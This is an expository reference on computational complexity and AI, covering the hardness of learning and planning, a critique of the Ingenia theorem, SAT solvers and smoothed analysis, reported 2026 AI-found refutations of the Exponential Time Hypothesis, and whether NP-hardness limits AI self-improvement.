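In 1992, Avrim Blum and Ronald Rivest studied a neural network with two hidden units and one output unit. Each unit outputs 1 if the weighted sum of its inputs reaches a threshold and 0 otherwise. They proved that deciding whether any weights make this network fit a given set of examples is NP-complete, meaning that the problem is both in NP and NP-hard.

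The proof starts from another NP-hard problem, that of dividing people between two rooms so that no committee is entirely in one room. Each person becomes an input. The empty set of people and each committee get the label 1, while each person alone gets 0. In the simplest case, the output is 1 only if both hidden units output 1. Each lone person must then make at least one unit output 0, and we put the person in that unit's room. If a whole committee were in one room, its members' weights for that room's unit would add up to even further below the threshold, so the unit would output 0 and the committee would get the wrong label. Weights that fit the examples therefore give a valid division. A few extra examples extend the proof to other kinds of output unit.

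As *The Mathematics of AI Winters* (2026) points out, the theorem concerns only the hardest sets of examples. It also assumes a network just large enough to fit the examples, but developers normally train much larger ones.

Blum and Rivest found a case where a richer form makes learning easier. Suppose the output is 1 when exactly one of the two hidden units outputs 1. Fitting this network is also hard, but a single unit that takes products of pairs of inputs can compute the same function. For 100 yes-or-no inputs, it needs about 5,000 weights, and linear programming can find them in polynomial time.

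### Learning as codebreaking

Some classes are hard to learn whatever form the answer takes, if modern cryptography is secure. Michael Kearns and Valiant showed this in 1989 using public-key encryption, where anybody can encrypt a message but only the owner of a secret key can decrypt it.

An attacker can encrypt as many random bits as they like, and each coded message paired with its original bit is a labelled example of the decryption rule. A learner that could use these examples to predict new bits even slightly better than a coin toss would break the code. The decryption rule is also short and quick to apply with the key. Kearns and Valiant concluded that no efficient method can learn every rule that a small logical formula can express, or every rule that a neural network with a certain fixed number of layers can compute.

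The argument needs more than P ≠ NP. A code is useless if only a few of its messages are hard to read, so cryptographers assume that typical messages are hard. Theorists have tried for decades to replace this assumption with NP-hardness. In 2008 Benny Applebaum, Boaz Barak and David Xiao showed that the usual kinds of proof can't do this unless several complexity classes that theorists believe to be different are equal.

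Blanc and colleagues got around this barrier by limiting the number of examples. Each rule in their class hides a logical formula. Each input contains a formula and a position. If the formula matches the hidden one, the label is the bit at that position in its solution, which is encoded with an error-correcting code. Otherwise the label is 0. A single useful example reveals the hidden formula, and a learner with unlimited time can then solve it and predict every label. A learner with little time can instead wait until it has seen most of the bits and use the code to recover the rest.

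For a formula with n variables, the learner that waits for more data needs a number of examples proportional to n. If NP problems are hard for randomised algorithms, no polynomial-time learner can learn from a number proportional to log n. The class is artificial, but it shows that extra data can replace intractable computation.

Shuichi Hirahara proved in 2022 that learning short programs is NP-hard. The learner may use any efficient program within a length limit, so the task lies between proper and improper learning. Lattimore and Hutter's method of picking the simplest labelling is incomputable. Requiring the program to run quickly makes the search computable, but Hirahara's theorem implies that the search is still intractable in the worst case. The theorem may not apply to a learner that accepts a much longer program.

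### Parity with noise

Parity, the rule that gradient descent had trouble learning earlier, becomes hard for every known method once some labels are wrong. Suppose each example has 100 bits, its label depends on whether an odd number of the bits in a secret subset are 1, and a random tenth of the labels are wrong. A few hundred examples are almost certainly enough to identify the right subset, but there are 2^100 subsets to try.

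The equation method from earlier adds equations together until each unknown stands alone, so the mistakes pile up. If we add k equations, the result is correct with probability

½ + ½ × 0.8^k

For k = 50, which is typical with 100 unknowns, that is 50.0007 per cent. Blum, Adam Kalai and Hal Wasserman published a more efficient way to combine equations in 2000, but its running time still grows as 2 to the power of a constant times n/log n. Cryptographers have built codes on the assumption that no polynomial-time method exists.

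For a large family of methods, theorists can prove the difficulty without any assumption. Kearns introduced statistical queries in 1993 to describe learners that use only averages over the data. Such a learner can query how often any property of an example and its label occurs, and it receives an answer correct to within some tolerance, say 0.001.

On a random input, the parity of one subset of the bits doesn't help predict the parity of a different subset, so the squares of a query's correlations with all 2^100 parity rules add up to at most 1. At most a million of the rules can have a correlation above 0.001. For all the others, the same uninformative answer is within the tolerance, so each query rules out at most a million of about 10^30 possibilities. The learner may need more than 10^24 queries.

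Gradient descent adjusts the weights using averages over examples, which in practice it estimates only roughly, so the argument explains much of its difficulty with parity. By the same argument, learning the earlier rule with ten relevant bits among 1,000 would take more than 10^17 queries, even if every label were correct.

The limit doesn't apply to every use of a neural network. Emmanuel Abbe and Colin Sandon showed in 2020 that gradient descent can imitate any efficient learning algorithm if it uses one example at a time and starts from specially designed weights. The limit also doesn't apply to solving equations, which uses individual examples exactly.

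### Planning

An agent also has to choose what to do, and that can be hard even if it has nothing left to learn. Christos Papadimitriou and John Tsitsiklis classified the main cases in 1987.

In a fully observed Markov decision problem, the agent sees the current state of the world, and the probabilities of the next state depend only on that state and the agent's action. Working backward from the last step solves the problem in polynomial time. With 1,000 states, ten actions and 100 steps, this takes about a billion multiplications, or roughly a second. The problem is P-complete, or among the hardest in P, and theorists take this as a sign that extra processors can't speed it up dramatically. The method becomes impractical when there are too many states, and a world described by just 100 yes-or-no features has 2^100 of them.

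If the agent sees only part of the state, planning for a limited number of steps is PSPACE-complete. PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. It includes all of NP.

We can see the difficulty by turning 3-SAT into a planning problem. The environment picks one clause of a formula at random and hides it from the agent, which then sets the variables one at a time. The agent gets a reward of 1 if the hidden clause comes out true. If it could see the clause, it would only have to set one variable correctly. Since it can't, it is sure of the reward only if its settings make every clause true, so finding the best plan means solving 3-SAT. The number of states is small, only about 80,000 for a formula with 100 variables and 400 clauses. If coin tosses set some of the variables along the way, the problem becomes PSPACE-complete.

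Near-perfect planning can be much easier than perfect planning. In this game, an agent that tosses a coin for every variable gets an expected reward of 7/8 if each clause has three different variables. But Omid Madani, Steve Hanks and Anne Condon proved in 1999 that planning under partial observation is incomputable in general when the number of steps is unlimited.

### Which assumptions still hold

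AI systems settled several major questions in complexity theory in October 2026, so it is worth checking what each result depends on.

| What is hard | Assumption | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Fitting the three-node network | P ≠ NP | Unproved, widely believed |
| Finding a 3-term formula, or a short program | NP problems are hard for randomised algorithms | Unproved, widely believed |
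| Learning decryption rules in any form | The code is secure | Unproved, and depends on the code |
| Parity with noise | The problem is itself the assumption | Unproved |
| Parity by statistical queries | None | Proved |
| Planning with partial observation | P ≠ PSPACE | Unproved, and follows if P ≠ NP |
| The sharpest trade-off of Blanc and colleagues | Randomised Exponential Time Hypothesis | Assumption false |

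For their sharpest result, Blanc and colleagues assumed that 3-SAT takes exponential time even for randomised algorithms, an assumption the October proofs refuted. Their main result is unaffected because it needs only the weaker assumption about NP. Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) adds that a statement can be true even if the hypothesis used to derive it is false.

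The security of codes is harder to check. Some of the codes that Kearns and Valiant used rely on factoring being hard. A large quantum computer could factor quickly, so those results apply only to ordinary computers. A practical attack on keys of one length wouldn't refute the assumption, which concerns how the difficulty grows as keys get longer. *The Mathocalypse* (Aaronson, 2026) picks out about a dozen of the 372 mathematical results that OpenAI released on October 6, and none is a fast method for factoring or noisy parity. This is only mild reassurance, since it leaves out most of the list.

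### The Ingenia theorem

*Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (van Rooij, Guest and colleagues, 2024) tries to apply these ideas to modern AI. It claims to prove that nobody can build human-like AI by machine learning in any realistic amount of time. The paper calls this result the Ingenia theorem, after Dr Ingenia, an imaginary engineer who has perfect data and can use any learning method, including ones not yet invented.

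Dr Ingenia can draw as many samples as she likes from a distribution D of situations and the ways people behave in them. A situation s is a string of n bits. Out of a finite set B of possible behaviours, people might show any of those in a smaller set Bₛ. She has to find a program A of at most K bits that satisfies

P(A(s) is in Bₛ) ≥ |Bₛ|/|B| + ε(n)

The fraction is the chance that a random behaviour would count as human-like. She only has to beat it by a small margin ε(n), such as 1/n, and her method only has to succeed with some small probability δ(n). Both can shrink as situations get more complex, but no faster than polynomially. With 1,000-bit situations and a margin of 1/n, a program would only have to beat chance by a tenth of a percentage point.

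The proof uses a problem called Perfect-vs-Chance, which van Rooij and colleagues take from Hirahara's work. We can sample inputs x with labels y of 0 or 1, and we know that either some efficient program of at most k bits gets every label right, or no program that short does noticeably better than a coin toss. Telling these cases apart is intractable if, as is usually assumed, randomised algorithms can't efficiently solve every problem in NP.

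Now suppose Dr Ingenia had a fast method. We could use it to solve Perfect-vs-Chance:

1. Treat each x as a situation and each y as the human behaviour, and set K equal to k.
2. Run her method many times on fresh samples.
3. Test each program that comes out on more samples and keep the best.
4. Answer "perfect" if that program clearly beats a coin toss, and "chance" if it doesn't.

If a perfect program exists, Dr Ingenia's method will probably find one that beats chance. If none exists, no program of the permitted length can beat chance. Testing easily distinguishes the two cases, because a program that gets 60 per cent right on 10,000 new samples is almost certainly not guessing. Perfect-vs-Chance would then be tractable, which contradicts Hirahara's result, so her method can't exist.

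Van Rooij and colleagues argue that any AI system made in the near future is a "decoy" that must be "wrong in exponentially many situations", however impressive it looks. They also argue that building the mind one ability at a time wouldn't help, because a fast way to put the parts together would amount to a fast method for building the whole.

### Where the proof goes wrong

Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, found the gap in the first step. The samples in Perfect-vs-Chance can come from any distribution that a computer can sample efficiently, but the proof treats them as human behaviour. A method that learns from human behaviour may fail on those samples, and may therefore not solve Perfect-vs-Chance. The proof works only if Dr Ingenia's method has to learn from every such distribution. In that case the theorem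 shows only that some efficiently computable rules are unlearnable, which theorists have known since Valiant's work in 1984.

Guerzhoy shows that the argument, if it were sound, would also rule out tasks that computers can already learn. Nothing in the mathematics is specific to people, so we could replace "human behaviour" with "the labels in ImageNet" and conclude that no computer can learn to classify those photographs. Neural networks have done so since 2012. A similar substitution would show that a computer can't learn to tell dark pictures from bright ones.

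Van Rooij and colleagues say that their idealised conditions give a lower bound on the difficulty of the real task. This doesn't follow, because although clean data and a low pass mark make the task easier, requiring success on every distribution makes it harder, possibly by far more.

A repaired proof would have to define human behaviour mathematically and show that this distribution is hard to learn. Guerzhoy considers the argument that some human behaviour might be as hard to predict as the output of encryption, because people can follow almost any algorithm with pen and paper, including encryption. He replies that the data might include the intermediate steps, or a program for the same algorithm, and either could make learning much easier. If the data leave out a secret key on purpose, failing to predict the result is neither surprising nor interesting.

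Another problem with this repair is that Dr Ingenia's program has to beat chance only on average, so it could fail on every encrypted message and still pass if it did well at ordinary conversation. For the proof to work, nearly all human behaviour would have to be hard to predict, but people predict each other reasonably well every day.

The limit on program length also matters, because the proof sets it at exactly the length for which Hirahara's problem is hard, whereas developers don't need a program anywhere near the shortest one that works. Cryptographic results would still rule out learning from every distribution if longer programs were allowed, but like Hirahara's result, they don't concern human behaviour.

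Guerzhoy's objection defeats the proof but, as he says, doesn't show that human-like AI is possible. His reply appeared in 2026 in *Computational Brain & Behavior*, the journal that had published the theorem. There seems to be no published rejoinder. In a later article, *Combining Psychology with Artificial Intelligence*, van Rooij and Guest repeat their claim that the theorem rules out human-level AI by machine learning, and predict that the sun will die before anyone achieves it. They don't address the objection.

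*Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism* (Guerzhoy, 2026) adds an argument from evolution. Physical processes on Earth produced people who can use language, so if producing such beings is intractable for any physical process, either P equals NP or something exponentially unlikely happened here. This is a fair challenge to anyone who thinks human-level intelligence is intractable to produce by any means. It is less useful for estimating how much computation is needed, because evolution took billions of years, involved an enormous number of organisms, and didn't learn from samples of human behaviour.

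Even a correct version of the theorem would limit only how closely AI can imitate people, and a system can be very capable without doing things the way a person would. Aaronson reports that OpenAI's models proved the Unique Games Conjecture, a central open problem about approximation, and that the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz described the proof's main construction as "alien craziness". Moshkovitz had worked on the conjecture for much of her career.

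## Do worst-case bounds predict how hard real problems are?

Worst-case bounds often don't predict how hard real problems are. Programs now solve industrial satisfiability formulas with a million variables, although satisfiability is NP-hard. But nobody can solve some much smaller problems, including ones that cryptographers design to be hard.

### SAT solvers

Engineers use programs called SAT solvers to check circuit designs, verify software and plan schedules. To check a circuit, they write a formula that is satisfiable exactly when some input produces a wrong output. The formula may have a million variables, and a solver can often solve it within hours. A method that took 1.618ⁿ steps for n variables would need more than 10^200,000 steps.

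Most solvers alternate between guessing and deducing. Take the four clauses from the start of this reference:

(a or b or c) and (not a or b or d) and (not b or not c or d) and (not a or not b or not d)

Suppose the solver guesses that a and b are true. The last clause then forces d to be false, and the third clause forces c to be false, so two guesses have settled four variables. In an industrial formula, one guess may settle thousands.

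When the solver's guesses lead to a contradiction, it works out which ones were responsible and adds a clause that forbids that combination. If it has made 50 guesses and only two of them conflict, the new clause contains just those two variables and rules out a quarter of all possible settings.

This works well when a few variables control the rest. In 2003 Ryan Williams, Carla Gomes and Bart Selman examined a logistics formula with nearly 7,000 variables and found 12 that, once set correctly, made the rest easy to solve. Those 12 have only 4,096 possible settings. A solver starts without a list of the variables that matter, but its rules for choosing guesses often pick useful ones. Nobody has a theory that reliably predicts which formulas will be easy.

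The same solvers can fail on formulas that people find trivial. Suppose we want to put 31 pigeons in 30 holes with no two in the same hole. The formula for this has 930 variables, one for each pair of a pigeon and a hole, and it is clearly unsatisfiable because there are more pigeons than holes. But Armin Haken proved in 1985 that the kind of deduction these solvers use takes exponentially many steps on such formulas.

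*np hard does not mean easy* describes planning problems that become hard only in the last 0.01 per cent of improvement. Proving that no better plan exists amounts to a brute-force search. Engineers split such problems into smaller ones so that the solver can finish, but this gives up the guarantee of finding the best overall plan.

### The simplex method and smoothed analysis

A factory manager might want to know how much of each product to make for the highest profit, given limited materials and labour. If profits and requirements grow in proportion to the quantities, this is a linear program. With two products, the possible plans form a polygon, and one of its corners is a best plan. With n products, the plans form a many-sided solid in n dimensions.

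George Dantzig's simplex method of 1947 solves a linear program by starting at one corner of the feasible region and moving along edges to better corners until no neighbour is better. In practice, the number of moves is usually a few times the number of constraints. But in 1972 Victor Klee and George Minty constructed a slightly squashed n-dimensional cube on which a standard version of the method visits all 2ⁿ corners, which is about 10³⁰ when n is 100.

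Daniel Spielman and Shang-Hua Teng explained the difference in 2001. In their approach, called smoothed analysis, an adversary picks the worst input x, and then we add a small random error to each number in it:

smoothed time = the maximum, over inputs x, of the average of T(x + σg) over the random errors g

Here T is the running time and σ is the size of the errors. This is the ordinary worst case when σ is zero, but when σ is very large, the errors outweigh the adversary's choice and the result is an average over random inputs. Spielman and Teng proved that one version of the simplex method has a smoothed running time that is polynomial in the size of the problem and 1/σ.

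A simpler example shows why small errors can make such a difference. Suppose a method takes 1/|x| steps on a number x, up to a maximum of 2^100. At x = 0 it takes about 10^30 steps. If we add a random error between −0.01 and 0.01, the average falls to about 6,600 steps, because almost every number in that range is far enough from zero for the method to be fast.

Such errors are realistic for a factory that knows its costs only roughly. But the explanation is incomplete, because real linear programs contain many exact zeros (most products don't use most materials), and random errors would make those zeros nonzero.

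Leonid Khachiyan showed in 1979 that the ellipsoid method solves linear programs in polynomial time. But the simplex method is much faster in practice, so anyone who chose between the two by their worst cases would have picked the slower one.

### Random formulas

To produce a random 3-SAT formula, we pick three variables at random for each clause and negate each with probability 1/2. Nearly all such formulas are satisfiable when there are few clauses per variable and unsatisfiable when there are many. The change happens at about 4.26 clauses per variable, and formulas near this threshold tend to be the hardest to solve.

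Any given setting satisfies a random clause with probability 7/8. A formula with n variables and m clauses therefore has, on average,

2ⁿ × (7/8)^m

solutions. For 100 variables and 426 clauses, this is about 250,000. Yet close to half of these formulas have no solution at all, because the average comes mostly from formulas with a huge number of them.

Václav Chvátal and Endre Szemerédi proved in 1988 that standard deduction takes exponentially many steps on almost all random formulas with enough clauses to be unsatisfiable. These formulas lack the small set of controlling variables that makes industrial formulas easier to solve. Ordinary solvers cannot prove that a random formula with 1,000 variables and just enough clauses to be unsatisfiable is in fact unsatisfiable, so such a formula can be much harder than an industrial one with a million variables. *Results on a Super Strong Exponential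 Time Hypothesis* gives a method for solving random formulas with long clauses. The method beat the best worst-case bounds of its time but still takes exponential time.

### Cryptography and Impagliazzo's five worlds

Cryptographers need problems that are hard on average, but they also need to know the answers. Knowing the answer is simple with factoring, because whoever multiplies the two primes already knows them.

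For some problems, if any inputs are hard, then hard inputs are common. The discrete logarithm problem is to find x, given a prime p, a number g and the remainder when g^x is divided by p. Multiplying that remainder by g^r for a random r gives a random problem whose answer is x + r, and subtracting r from that answer gives x. So a method that solves one in 100 random problems for a given p and g can solve any problem with that p and g in about 100 tries, each with a new r.

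NP-hardness doesn't guarantee anything like this. In 1995 Russell Impagliazzo described five worlds we might be living in, depending on which kinds of hardness exist:

| World | Problems in NP | Codes |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithmica | All easy | Almost none are secure |
| Heuristica | Hard in the worst case, easy on average | Almost none are secure |
| Pessiland | Hard on average, but nobody can produce hard problems with known answers | Almost none are secure |
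| Minicrypt | Hard on average, and people can produce hard problems with known answers | Secure if both sides already share a secret key |
| Cryptomania | As in Minicrypt | Secure public-key encryption also exists |

Impagliazzo illustrated these worlds with a teacher who wants to set problems that a brilliant pupil can't solve. In Heuristica, hard problems exist, but the teacher would need about as long to find one as the pupil would to solve it. In Pessiland, the teacher can easily set hard problems but can't solve them either.

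Nobody has proved which of these worlds we live in. Everyday internet security depends on the assumption that it is Cryptomania, and so does the earlier argument that some decryption rules cannot be learned quickly. A proof that P and NP are different would rule out Algorithmica but not Heuristica, where NP-hardness would rarely cause trouble in practice.

### The disproof of the Exponential Time Hypothesis

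Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi proposed the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which holds that every algorithm for 3-SAT with n variables needs at least 2^(cn) steps in the worst case, for some fixed c above zero. The strong version (SETH) adds that c approaches 1 as clauses get longer, which would make trying every setting of the variables nearly the best method.

Few theorists expected a resolution soon. In *On the Strong Exponential*, an undated talk, Ryan Williams said he believed SETH was false and called this "the minority opinion". Computational Complexity's *The Moral Hazard of Avoiding Complexity Assumptions* (2016) listed SETH and the Unique Games Conjecture among assumptions that computer scientists were unlikely to disprove soon.

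On 16 October 2026, an internal Claude model found an algorithm that refutes both hypotheses. According to Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026), the model had no human input and produced 14 million tokens of output. OpenAI's model independently found a different algorithm, which OpenAI announced on 26 October. Both companies published proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. OpenAI's Lean proof covers a slightly weaker bound that still refutes the hypothesis.

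In *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*, OpenAI called its manuscripts "raw research data" and invited outside experts to organise the work of understanding them. The experts for this proof are Impagliazzo, Paturi and Williams.

OpenAI's algorithm counts all the satisfying settings of a formula, which is at least as hard as finding out whether there are any. Apart from a polynomial factor, it takes at most

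2^(C · n · log log n / √log n)

steps, where C is a constant that depends on the length of the clauses. Since √log n grows faster than log log n, the exponent eventually falls below any fixed fraction of n.

### How the algorithms work

Dias and Lima (2026), in *Limits and Constants of OpenAI's Claimed ETH Refutation*, explain OpenAI's main method with a small example. Five of the eight possible settings of a, b and c satisfy the formula (a or b) and (b or c). Because the two clauses share b, we can't count the solutions of each separately and multiply, as we could if they had no variable in common.

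The method gives each clause a score of 1 if it is true and 0 if it is false. Multiplying the two scores and adding up the products over all settings gives 5. Now replace b in the second clause with the mixture (1 − T)b + Tc, where T is a number we can vary. The total changes as follows:

- If c is true, the second clause still scores 1, and the first clause is true for three settings of a and b. This contributes 3.
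- If c is false, the second clause scores 1 − T when b is true and 0 otherwise. There are two settings with b true, so this contributes 2(1 − T).

The total is 5 − 2T. At T = 1, the second clause no longer contains b, and the formula splits into two parts, with three solutions for a and b and one for c, for a product of 3. The height and slope of a straight line at one point determine the whole line, so a height of 3 and a slope of −2 at T = 1 give the true count, 5, at T = 0.

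Calculating the slope takes the most computation because it involves both groups of variables again. For a large formula, the total is a polynomial of high degree, and the algorithm has to calculate it at several values of T. Even at those values, the groups don't separate completely, because clauses in one group may depend on the others through short summaries, such as how many variables in a group are true. Small groups are quick to count but require more summaries, and the proof shows how to balance counting time against the number of summaries.

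Anthropic's algorithm instead divides the formula into many groups that share bits and merges them in stages. Majdoddin (2026), in *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm*, explains that each stage squares the number of groups it can handle. This doubles the logarithm of that number, while the exponent per shared bit falls by a factor of √2. Quadrupling the logarithm therefore halves the exponent, which is where √log n comes from.

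Shiva Kintali and Ryan O'Donnell published simpler proofs within days, giving up the best bound for clarity. In November Noam Mazor and Rafael Pass posted an elementary 18-page proof. Cook (2026), in *An elementary refutation of ETH*, quotes them as saying that the main ideas were their own but that ChatGPT was "invaluable" in exploring definitions and approaches.

### How large the formula has to be

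We can see how slowly the bound improves by setting C to 1 and using logarithms to base 2:

| Variables, n | Exponent as a share of n |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | 105% |
| 65,536 | 100% |
| 1 million | 97% |
| 2^256, or about 10^77 | 50% |
| 2^1,900, or about 10^572 | 25% |

At 1,000 variables, the new bound is higher than the number of steps needed to try every setting. It drops below the 1985 algorithm's 1.618ⁿ steps, or about 2^(0.69n), only at about 5 × 10^25 variables.

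These figures depend on the value of C, which OpenAI's paper doesn't give. The paper uses natural logarithms, and with C = 1 its exponent would already be less than n for ordinary formulas and would reach n/2 at about 10^32 variables. Dias and Lima calculate that, with natural logarithms, the bound beats 2ⁿ only above about 10^126 variables if C is 3, or about 10^3,517 if C is 10.

Recht (2026) pointed out in *Galactus the Devourer* that OpenAI's algorithm simply runs an exhaustive search on any formula below an astronomical size. He put the threshold at 10^(10^25) variables, a figure he got from ChatGPT.

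Recht is right about the exhaustive search, but his figure, close to 2^(2^85), is probably much too high. It comes from reading one of the conditions in OpenAI's paper literally, and Majdoddin argues that the proof doesn't need that condition. Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, calculated the thresholds from OpenAI's own parameters. The version of the algorithm in the appendix of OpenAI's paper, which achieves the best bound, runs an exhaustive search on every input with fewer than 2^131,071 variables and clauses. The version in the main text does so below about 2^(10^10) variables. These differences don't matter in practice, since even a formula with 2^131,071 variables wouldn't fit in the universe.

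Anthropic's algorithm has the same problem. For formulas with one clause per variable, Majdoddin estimates that the original version beats the best known methods only above 2^33,858 clauses, and lowers this threshold to about 2^420. For 3-SAT in general, the lowered threshold is still 2^(8.6 billion) variables. Majdoddin also proves, in a simplified model of the computation required, that no algorithm in a class that includes Anthropic's can help with general 3-SAT below about 2^6,000 variables.

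### Recht's criticism of asymptotic efficiency

Both are galactic algorithms, like Hutter's method of searching for faster programs. An algorithm can be important to theorists without being useful in practice. László Babai found a way to determine whether two networks have the same structure that is much faster in the worst case, but *waves hazards and guesses* (2016) reports that Babai himself thinks it can't compete with existing code, which almost always solves the problem extremely well.

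Recht blames the field's definition of efficiency. In 1965 Jack Edmonds proposed calling an algorithm "good" if some well-defined function of the input size limits its running time on every input. Later theorists settled on polynomial functions, so an algorithm that takes n^1000 steps counts as efficient. Edmonds had warned that a rigid criterion could hold back practical work, and cited the simplex method as an algorithm whose quality was still an open question. Recht thinks theorists forgot the warning and produced thousands of results "unmoored from the realities of computation".

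The criticism is fair when the new algorithms are judged as tools. But it applies equally to the hypothesis they refuted, which was also a claim about what happens as n grows without limit. The hypothesis didn't determine how long any particular formula would take to solve, so refuting it doesn't make that formula easier.

### What the disproof leaves alone

Whether P equals NP is still an open question. Computational Complexity reports that the best methods for two other famous problems haven't changed either. Subset sum, finding numbers in a list of n numbers that add up to a given total, still takes about 2^(n/2) steps. The travelling salesman problem, finding the shortest route through n cities, still takes about 2ⁿ.

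It may seem odd that a faster method for 3-SAT doesn't speed up every problem in NP. The reason is that translating a problem into 3-SAT can add variables. To describe a route by writing each city's position in binary, we need about n log n variables. If we put n log n in place of n in the new bound, the exponent becomes roughly

n · √log n · log log n

which is larger than n, so we would do better to use the old method.

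Some problems do benefit, because translating them adds few variables. *Monotone Local Search with Sample-Dependent Running Times* (2026) gives vertex cover and independent set as examples. Vertex cover means finding a small set of points that touches every link in a network, and independent set means finding a large set of points with no links between them. If the chosen points must also form a connected network, the obvious translation again needs about n log n variables and the gain disappears.

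Hundreds of other results assumed ETH. *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH* (Brunner, Demaine and colleagues, 2026) shows that many of them still hold in a slightly weaker form under the Satisfiability Hypothesis of 1990. This hypothesis is equivalent to the claim that no algorithm can solve 3-SAT in 2^(n^0.99) steps, or in 2^(n^a) steps for any other fixed a below 1. The new algorithms are consistent with this because their exponent eventually exceeds n^0.99 and every other such power. Dias and Lima also prove that the simplest form of OpenAI's method needs at least about 2^(c√n) steps, for some constant c, on random formulas with more than three clauses per variable.

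Other assumptions were refuted in the same month. *Exhaustive Search Is Hard to Beat in Constant Depth for Hyperclique* (2026) mentions 3SUM, the problem of finding three numbers in a list that add up to zero. Theorists had conjectured that it takes about n² steps, but Josh Alman and Virginia Vassilevska Williams solved it in n^1.9992. On a million numbers, that would save about 1 per cent of the steps even if both algorithms had the same constant factors. The paper argues that these refutations make it more important to prove lower bounds without assuming any hypothesis.

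### When approximate answers are hard too

Some NP-hard problems become tractable if we accept a slightly worse answer. For many others, the Unique Games Conjecture, which OpenAI's models proved in 2026, implies that the best known approximation guarantees are optimal unless P equals NP.

In a unique game, we assign one of several labels to each variable. Each constraint links two variables, and for every label of one it allows exactly one label of the other. If the labels are 0 to 4, for example, a constraint might require y to be two more than x, starting again from 0 after 4. If all the constraints can hold together, the game is easy, because we can try each label for one variable and follow the constraints to find the others. If only 99 per cent can hold, following them can give us the wrong labels.

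Subhash Khot conjectured in 2002 that the second kind of game is very hard. *What the Machine Invented* (2026) gives the exact theorem, which is that for any ε and δ between 0 and 1/2, there is a number of labels for which it is NP-hard to distinguish games where a share of at least 1 − ε of the constraints can hold at once from games where a share of at most δ can. The proof translates 3-SAT formulas into such games, and its Lean version takes up 475 files.

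Max-Cut is the problem of dividing the points of a network into two groups so that as many links as possible run between the groups. Assigning each point by coin toss cuts half the links on average. In 1995 Michel Goemans and David Williamson published a polynomial-time method that cuts, on average, at least 0.878 times the largest possible number.

Their method first places the points on a high-dimensional sphere, with linked points as far apart as possible overall, and then cuts the sphere in half at random. If the angle between two linked points is θ, the cut separates them with probability θ/180°. The arrangement also gives an upper limit on how many links any division can cut. Each link contributes (1 − cos θ)/2 to that limit. The ratio of a link's probability of being cut to its contribution is lowest at about 134°, where it is 0.744/0.847, or 0.878.

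*On the Hardness of 4-to-1 Games with Perfect Completeness* (2026) explains that before 2026, theorists had proved only that guaranteeing more than 16/17 (about 0.941) of the maximum cut is NP-hard. Earlier work had shown that the Unique Games Conjecture would close the gap, so guaranteeing even 0.879 is now known to be NP-hard. Aaronson quotes Moshkovitz as observing that OpenAI also released direct proofs for Max-Cut and a large family of related problems that don't need the conjecture.

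Vertex cover has a similar limit. If we repeatedly pick a link that no chosen point touches and add both its ends, we get at most twice as many points as necessary. No polynomial-time method can guarantee 1.99 times as many unless P equals NP.

These limits also describe worst cases. For example, in a ring of five points, each linked to its two neighbours, the best division cuts four of the five links. Goemans and Williamson's method places neighbours 144 degrees apart on a sphere, so it separates each linked pair with probability 0.8 and cuts four links on average. This placement also gives an upper limit of 4.52, which proves that no division can cut more than four, because the number of cut links must be a whole number.

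## Does self-improvement require solving the hard problems?

An AI system that helps to design its successor will run into NP-hard problems, because human engineers already do. Some people conclude that these problems will stop AI from improving itself. Their argument has four premises:

1. To improve an AI system, somebody has to solve certain design problems.
2. Those problems are hard in the worst case.
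3. The cases that actually come up are hard too.
4. Approximate solutions aren't good enough.

If all four are true, self-improvement stalls however intelligent the system is.

Yampolskiy (2015), in *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software*, comes closest to this argument. He thinks that if P and NP are different, computers will only ever solve some problems approximately, and better solutions will come from extra hardware rather than greater intelligence. Keith Adams, who helped start Facebook's AI research laboratory, makes a broader claim in Pebblebed's *"Intelligence" is not a technical term. Hardness is*. He argues that nobody can prove theorems about "intelligence" because it has no precise definition, whereas hardness does, and that hard problems limit any AI just as they limit people. The essayist Gwern disagrees in *Complexity no Bar to AI*,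 calling every premise of a similar argument questionable or false.

### Compilers and chip layouts

Compilers, which translate programs into instructions for a processor, face an NP-hard problem almost every time they run. A processor works fastest on values in its registers, but it may have only 16 registers. Two variables can share a register if the program never needs both at once. If we draw a point for each variable and link any two that the program needs at once, assigning registers becomes the colouring problem described earlier, with 16 colours instead of three. In 1981 Gregory Chaitin and colleagues showed that any network of links can arise from some program, so the worst case can occur.

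Chaitin's compiler dealt with this using a simple rule. It set aside any variable with fewer than 16 links, because a register would always be left over for it, and repeated this with the variables that remained. If every remaining variable had 16 or more links, it moved one to slower memory and continued. The resulting program was correct but might run slightly slower than the best possible one. In 2005 several researchers found that the colouring becomes easy if the compiler first rewrites the program so that each variable gets its value in only one place, although choosing which variables to move to memory is still hard.

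Chip designers have a similar problem when they arrange the parts of a chip to keep the wires short. There are about 10^158 ways to put 100 blocks in 100 positions. Since the 1980s, programs have handled this by swapping blocks at random and keeping the swaps that shorten the wires. They also keep a few that don't, to avoid getting stuck. The chip still works if the wires end up 5 per cent longer than necessary.

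People who design AI hardware and software face problems that are hard in the worst case, but they don't have to solve them perfectly. NP-hardness is also a property of an infinite family of problems, whereas somebody designing next year's chip has only one to solve. As a defender of the argument can point out, chips keep getting more complicated, so designers face larger problems from the family over time, but they can also partly choose which problems they face. They can build a chip from many copies of a standard block, or choose a neural network that gradient descent can train.

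### When the cases really are hard

Some readers trained in complexity theory think Gwern dismisses hardness too easily. Airlines can't find the best possible flight schedule, and nobody has a reliable way to find every bug in a program. These problems are hard in theory and in practice, though nobody designed them to be. Encryption may even be a misleadingly mild example, because cryptographers need problems that become easy with a key, which most hard problems lack.

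The intractability of optimal learning is a good reason not to treat a future AI as all-powerful, but a weaker reason to expect self-improvement to stall, because a system can often do well without solving the hard problem. Working out who wins from an arbitrary Go position on a large board is probably intractable, yet programs beat the best human players. Gwern quotes a similar point by Scott Aaronson, that machines could outdo people without solving every NP problem if their imperfect methods were better than ours.

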